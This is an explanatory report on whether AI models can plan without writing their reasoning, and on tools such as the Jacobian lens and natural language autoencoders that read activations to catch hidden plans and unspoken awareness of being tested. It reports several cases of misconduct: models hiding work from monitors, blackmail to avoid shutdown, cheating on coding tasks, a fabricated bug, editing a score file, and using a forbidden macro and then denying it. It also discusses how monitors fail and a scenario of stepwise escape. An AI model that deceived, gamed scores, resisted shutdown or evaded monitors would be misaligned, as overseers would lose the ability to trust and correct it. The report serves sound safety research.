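The most reassuring result concerns tasks that do require written reasoning. OpenAI chose maths problems that take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, then asked it to solve one secretly while doing an unrelated programming job and to hide the answer in the code. Astra could solve the problems, but a monitor with access to everything it wrote and did always detected the secret work.

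This experiment tests the serial argument by checking whether a model can hide long reasoning in its text. Astra couldn't, though it can fill a chain of thought with irrelevant scenery when no reasoning is required. On other tasks, it evaded monitors less often when it reasoned for longer, apparently because it had more chances to mention what it was doing. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to misbehaviour that requires no chain of thought.

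I think that inference is sound for now, with two reservations. The monitor was looking specifically for irrelevant maths, and an overseer usually won't know what a hidden plan is about. Astra may also need no written working for a problem that took Sol a page, so OpenAI's finding offers protection against fewer plans as models get stronger.

The cause of the change affects how fast the boundary will move. OpenAI is still investigating the cause, but it is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of the chain of thought, and quite confident that new architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. That control grew more during reinforcement learning than it had in earlier models, and performance without a chain of thought improved alongside it. OpenAI's statement about architecture covers only control, so looped layers could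 still have contributed to the jump in unwritten reasoning. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, treats it as an open question whether the loops have anything to do with hiding chains of thought, and *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that some people read too much into the loops.

The latter also quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki: "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing." OpenAI says it won't let monitorability fall below a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model is aligned, and it is looking into monitors that read activations. Such monitors would give white-box methods a larger role as the written reasoning becomes less informative.

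### Planning and other unwritten reasoning

Most of this evidence is about reasoning in general rather than planning. A model can answer a hard maths question in one pass by combining facts it knows, without representing any later word or action. A short or empty chain of thought shows that something is missing from the text, but it may be a plan, a calculation or a hint the model used.

The outside study comes closest to testing planning, because a few of its tasks require looking ahead. In the Tower of London, for example, the solver rearranges balls on pegs to match a target, and a careless early move can make extra moves necessary later. The table gives the share of problems each model solved without writing down its reasoning, and the problem length at which Astra succeeds half the time.

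| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% | 24 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
| Tower of London | 37% | 70% | 17 seconds |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes |

Astra improved a great deal on chess and the Tower of London, so stronger models can do more of whatever these tasks require without writing it down. But its horizons on them are far shorter than on maths. Its horizon is half an hour on maths and closer to a minute on the tasks most like planning, so the maths figure overstates how much planning it can do without writing. The estimates for single tasks are rough, though, and chess puzzles reward recognizing familiar patterns as well as looking ahead.

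A minute of unwritten reasoning may be enough for a model to do some harm. One commenter on the study argued that even the equivalent of four minutes of human thought would let a model consider whether it wants to escape and pick a first step that looks harmless, and that it could repeat this as often as it liked during a long task. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes would not be enough for serious long-term planning or for evading good monitors, provided AI companies were reasonably competent, but found the trend extremely concerning.

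The point about repetition exposes a gap in the serial argument. A model with a lasting aim could carry out a long scheme without one long chain of reasoning, by working out a short move at each step, looking at the result, and then working out the next. A chess player can play a decent game this way, planning only a few moves ahead. No single pass would contain the whole scheme, and the model might never have to write it down. But it would have to do without the long deliberation that difficult schemes probably need, and its actions would be visible throughout.

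These measurements don't show whether Astra plans in Hanna and Ameisen's sense, because they record only what the model wrote and did. Researchers could test this more directly by taking a puzzle that a model solves without writing out its reasoning and looking in its activations for the third or fourth move before it gives the first. If changing the representation of that later move also changed the first move, the model would have chosen its first move to suit its plan.

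## Whether newer tools catch unwritten plans in real models

Attribution graphs need a transcoder that takes a lot of compute to train, and each short prompt takes hours of human work. That is too slow for long transcripts, which also reveal less as models write down less of their reasoning. In 2026 Anthropic published two tools that read activations more directly. The Jacobian lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words, and a natural language autoencoder turns it into a written description. Anthropic's researchers have tried both on rhymes, on models with planted goals and on Claude models before their release.

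### Words a model is ready to say

The logit lens, which reads tokens straight off activations, works poorly in earlier layers because those layers represent concepts in a different form from the final layer. Gurnee and colleagues correct for this by measuring how an activation affects the rest of the computation. A very small change to the activation at one token carries through the remaining layers and alters the final activations at that token and every later one. For changes this small, the effect is linear, so a table of numbers called a Jacobian can describe it.

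A Jacobian from a single prompt would mix a general readiness to say a word with whatever the model was doing with that word at the time. The researchers therefore average over a thousand passages of ordinary text:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t) ], with t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ(t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and h_final(t′) is the residual stream after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The fraction is the Jacobian, meaning the effect of a small change in the first on the second, and E is the average over positions and passages. This gives one matrix, J_ℓ, for each layer. To read an activation, they compute

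scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ)).

J_ℓ translates the activation into the form the final layer uses, and norm rescales it. W_U, the model's own matrix, converts the result into token scores, and softmax turns those scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends, across many contexts, to make the model output now or later.

The lens is suitable for finding plans because it detects words the model may produce later, and a planned rhyme is not the next word. It also takes little work to build and use. Reading an activation takes one matrix multiplication per layer, nobody has to label features, and averaging over ten passages is enough to outperform the logit lens.

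Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In its middle layers, the lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses "spider" to reach its answer, the researchers measured how much of each activation lay along the direction for "spider" and how much along the direction for "ant". When they swapped the two amounts and changed nothing else, the model answered "6".

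On 50 similar prompts, swapping the unspoken step for a random alternative produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the steps took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers. If the "spider" direction simply contained a little of "8", both swaps should work at the same depth.

### From "coming fight" to "morning light"

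The same researchers asked Claude to complete a couplet beginning "The soldier marched into the night,". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When they replaced "fight" with "light", the ending became "morning light".

This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for latent planning, because the swap changed both the planned word and the word leading up to it. It is weaker evidence than the carrot couplet because the researchers made the swap at every token. The result therefore doesn't show where the model stored its plan. The direction for "light" was also active when the model chose "morning", so a simple association between the two words may have contributed to that choice. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the whole line as changing, but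 the change reported in the paper covers only the last two words.

In a broader test, the researchers suppressed these representations by removing the ten most active lens directions at each token across a band of layers. They left in place the directions for words the model was already likely to say next, to disrupt its reasoning but not its speech. Claude still wrote fluently, and its scores for judging sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions barely changed. But its accuracy on questions like the spider one fell to near zero under the heaviest suppression, and its sonnets scored well below those of an unmodified Haiku 4.5. Translation and summarization also got worse, so the poor sonnets can't be attributed to lost planning alone.

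Suppressing the representations that the lens reads hurt Claude's performance on school maths much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues infer that writing replaces work the model would otherwise do in these representations. This is good news for overseers, because a model that stops writing its intermediate steps may still have to represent them where the lens can read them.

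### What the lens leaves out

Most of what Claude computes doesn't appear in the lens. At any layer, the active lens directions account for less than 10% of the variation in activations, but this small part has a disproportionate effect on Claude's answers. Researchers split Claude's representation of an unspoken step into the part the lens can read and the remainder. Swapping the readable part changed the answer 61% of the time, while swapping the remainder changed it 28% of the time. The second figure fell to 6% when they stopped the swapped concept from re-entering the readable part.

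Some tasks don't use the part of the model's processing that the lens can read. Claude can continue a passage with fixed-width lines and break each line at about the right place, which requires tracking its length. No number appeared in the lens while Claude read such a passage, and editing the count there didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the same edit changed the answer from 46 to 65. So the model had the information both times, but it appeared in the lens only when the model had to report it or work with it. A harmful habit might be just as invisible to the lens, which is one reason Gurnee and colleagues don't consider it sufficient for monitoring.

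The lens also has a limited vocabulary, with one direction per token. "Blackmail" is more than one token, so the lens shows only "black". An experimental extension covers about 12,700 common words, including "blackmail", but it sometimes shows the model's eventual answer and misses the steps before it. Even with a complete vocabulary, a list of words doesn't show how they fit together, so a harmful plan made of ordinary steps could go unnoticed.

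The readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. The researchers don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails to read what is there. They also can't make sense of some readouts in later layers.

### An outside replication

Anthropic published invited comments from outside experts as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One commentator, Neel Nanda, had worked with two junior researchers to build a lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda considers the paper's core claims replicated. As in Claude, they found unspoken steps in multilingual prompts with the lens, and swapping those steps changed the output.

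The rhyming and arithmetic tests failed to replicate. Nanda thinks this could be due to a mistake in the replication or to Qwen being a weaker model. For questions with an unspoken step, swapping that step had some effect, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. In a question about the capital of a country, for example, "France" and "Paris" may be so closely related inside Qwen that the model never takes two separate steps. So far, the evidence that the lens finds planned rhymes comes only from Claude.

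The team did find what may be a trace of Qwen recognizing that a rhyme is due, which a model has to do before it can plan one. After "the drummer boy marched in line," and a line break, the lens showed Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean", followed by "song" or "poem". The words alone suggest prose but the line break suggests verse, and Qwen seemed to be identifying which it was processing. Steering against these tokens made it less likely to recognize the kind of text. In one example chosen for illustration, it continued a rhyming poem without rhyme. Nanda calls the result preliminary.

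Nanda is favourable but cautious about the lens's practical value. Nanda sees it as a source of hypotheses to check with other methods, and expects many false positives. Nanda was very impressed by a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research and an automated tester returned fabricated results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. Claude ignored them and reported invented progress instead, which looks like plain dishonesty. But the words "fake", "injection" and "fraud" dominated in the lens while Claude was reading the results, which suggests that it took them for a prompt injection, text planted to manipulate it. Nanda wouldn't have thought of that explanation from the transcript.

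### Turning activations into descriptions

A natural language autoencoder avoids single words altogether. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents it as an answer to a weakness of older tools such as attribution graphs, whose output doesn't explain itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average of

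‖h − R(V(h))‖²,

where h is the original activation, V(h) is the verbalizer's description and R(V(h)) is the reconstruction. A description that leaves out something important leads to a poor reconstruction, so training favours informative descriptions. The finished versions recover 60% to 80% of the variation in activations, far more than the lens directions account for.

That formula doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in theory develop a private code. To keep the text readable, the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries, then penalize them for drifting too far from that starting point. They also checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning.

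The researchers found the "rabbit" plan in Claude Opus 4.6 in such a description, of the activation at the newline in the carrot couplet. To test it, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They passed the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two results, at the newline only. In one sample the model wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

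Because the edit was confined to the newline, it is better evidence of a stored plan than the swap from "fight" to "light". But it worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the edit may simply have made Opus more likely to say "mouse".

Another of their experiments avoids that problem. A user asked Opus for an odd number, while hidden instructions offered a reward for even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. The researchers then edited the description to say that even numbers earned a penalty. Steering the model with the edited description made odd answers much more common, even though the edit contained no specific number for the model to repeat.

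### Invented details

These descriptions often contain false statements, which is their main weakness. For the carrot couplet, the verbalizer quoted lines of verse that weren't in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Longer training didn't reduce the rate of false claims.

Broad themes in the descriptions are more reliable than details, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues established both rules by comparing descriptions with the text the model had read. Nobody can check claims about the model's intentions this way, so it is unclear how well the rules apply to hidden plans.

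One case from the audit of Opus 4.6 shows how much interpretation the results can require. Opus had to do a sum with a calculator that the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. It reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before it used the calculator, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. The researchers concluded that Opus had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone.

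Someone using the Jacobian lens might have reached a harsher conclusion. In what appears to be the same scenario, Gurnee and colleagues found the word "hiding" in the lens's output before the tool had returned anything. They attribute this to Opus's instructions, which described tool calls as private. A monitor that only searched for suspicious words would have reported a plan to conceal something when Opus had nothing to hide yet.

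### Goals that researchers planted, and behaviour they didn't

The model trained to please reward models is a harder test for these tools than it was for the transcoder, which was trained on documents describing the secret goal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate why the model misbehaved. Agents with natural language autoencoders did better than those with other tools, and could succeed even when neither they nor the autoencoder had been given the documents that created the goal. This partly answers the objection that researchers could find the goal only because they had shown it to their tools.

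The Jacobian lens, which also needs no such training, detected the same goal. At the start of the model's responses, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even for questions like "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared on any prompt in a version of the model without the goal. The logit lens missed both words in the model with the goal.

Results for another planted problem are harder to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues studied a model that was trained on synthetic documents about cheating on coding tasks and then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "trick" as the model began to answer. But many of these words already appeared after the training on documents, before reinforcement learning began. The lens may therefore have detected the subject of those documents as well as an intention the model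 had formed. The signal grew during reinforcement learning and shrank after safety training, as one would expect if it partly reflected the model's behaviour.

Both tools have also helped explain behaviour that nobody planted. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed the model fixed on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker, sometimes before any plausible clue. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, and added a line to its code stating that it had used none. The descriptions contained reasoning, absent from the model's text, about how to mislead whoever graded the work.

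Gurnee and colleagues report a similar case in which Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. "Realistic" appeared in the lens as the model decided to make the edit, and "manipulation" appeared as it typed the false values. Anyone who read the transcript closely could have seen the edit, but the lens adds evidence that it was not an accident, which affects how worrying it is. However, the researchers found such cases by reading individual transcripts, and they don't report how often the same words appear in innocent coding sessions.

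### The blackmail test that Claude saw through

Before releasing a model, developers test how it behaves when it has a reason to misbehave. The results mean little if the model behaves well only because it recognizes the test. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, can be easy to miss when the model doesn't mention it.

In one well-known test, Claude works as an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day. Some earlier Claude models threatened blackmail, but Sonnet 4.5 never did in 180 runs. Gurnee and colleagues read Sonnet 4.5's activations before it had written anything. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared near the start, "leverage" and "black" as it read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read about the shutdown.

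They then suppressed the lens directions for about 28 words of the latter kind, such as "fictional", "scenario" and "simulation". The share of runs in which Sonnet wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%. It now attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7%. In most of the others it still refused, often because it considered blackmail wrong whatever its situation. Recognizing the test was therefore only one reason for its good behaviour.

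Nanda objects that suppressing these directions may only stop the model from writing words like "test", and that a model that hasn't written them will act differently. The original runs are a partial check on this. Sonnet never mentioned a test in about 52 of them, and none of those ended in blackmail, whereas the 7% rate would have produced about four cases. This suggests that suppression did more than remove words, although those runs may have differed from the rest in other ways. Nanda also expects that some real effect remains.

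In the unaltered runs, the lens showed "leverage", "threatening" and "murder" just before Sonnet responded, but Sonnet never attempted blackmail. A monitor that treated these words as a plan would have raised a false alarm.

### Measuring awareness that a model doesn't mention

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 on a larger scale. In a version of the blackmail test, Opus declined and never mentioned being tested, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody can observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether their measure responded to changes that should affect that belief. The measure was higher on tests than in real use, moved in the expected direction when they steered the model, and fell when they rewrote tests to look more realistic.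 This held even where the model's text showed almost no awareness.

In 10 of 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, the rate of unverbalized awareness was above 5%. That threshold is fairly low. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if the description of any one token indicated it. If one description in a thousand did so by mistake, independently of the others, these errors alone would cause about 5% of transcripts to be counted, since 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049.

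Real conversations provide a better baseline than this made-up error rate. The measure flagged two of 50 internal sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and both were about designing evaluations. A rate slightly above 5% on some test therefore shows little by itself. The better evidence is that the measure changed as predicted when the researchers changed the tests.

The Jacobian lens gives broadly similar results. Gurnee and colleagues built a simple score from the words "fictional" and "simulation". The score was higher on 12 of 16 evaluations than in real Claude Code sessions, and it fell on all 11 sets of tests they rewrote to be more realistic. The agreement is reassuring, but both tools rely on Claude's own connections between activations and words, so they could share some mistakes.

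### Whether training leaves the readouts intact

A readout is useful for monitoring only if it stays connected to behaviour as developers keep training the model. Counterfactual reflection training tests that connection. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that if a model thinks with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say if interrupted should change how it thinks when uninterrupted.

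In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 started ten thousand tasks and was stopped at a random point in each. Each unfinished task was then followed by a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and a thoughtful answer based on Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Haiku was trained only to produce these answers, not to continue the tasks.

Afterward the researchers tested Haiku without any such questions. In one test, Haiku had to summarize the progress of an AI agent whose transcript showed that it had failed to find a software bug and had secretly created one. On a scale where 1 means presenting the fake bug as real, Haiku's average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In another test, Haiku played professional roles with hidden instructions to mislead the user, and its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

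Words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" had become more active in the lens while Haiku read these prompts. When the researchers suppressed them, the dishonesty score rose back to 0.22, so these new representations accounted for most of the improvement. On the role-playing test, suppression raised the score to 0.23, which reversed only part of the improvement. The trained model's better behaviour on that test must also depend on something outside the chosen list of words.

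In this experiment, training changed the readouts and the behaviour together, and the readouts still showed something the model was using. But the training was unrelated to monitoring. If developers trained a model against its own readouts, the readouts might become less informative.

### From audits to routine monitoring

People can't read every activation by hand, so routine monitoring would depend on software. Gurnee and colleagues gave an AI auditor either the lens or natural language autoencoders and asked it to assess 18 claims about six Opus 4.6 transcripts. The auditor did about as well with the lens as with the autoencoders on four transcripts, including the carrot couplet. On the transcript in which Opus gave an even number for a reward, it scored 4.5 out of 10 with the lens and 10 with the autoencoders. A description can state who is rewarding what, which the word "reward" on a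 list leaves unclear. However, the comparison favoured the autoencoders because the correct answers came from the paper that introduced them.

Even a small rate of false alarms becomes a problem at scale. In one set of audit transcripts, the autoencoder method found unspoken awareness of a test at 198 of about 94,000 positions. If a monitor that used less compute caught all 198 and wrongly flagged only 5% of the other positions, it would produce about 4,700 false alarms, or 24 for each correct one. It could still help choose which transcripts a slower method should examine, which is roughly the role Gurnee and colleagues propose for the lens.

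Anthropic is optimistic that the lens can catch safety problems that its monitoring systems might miss. But the results published so far come from audits and experiments, and no developer is known to run either tool on a deployed model to catch unwritten plans as they form.
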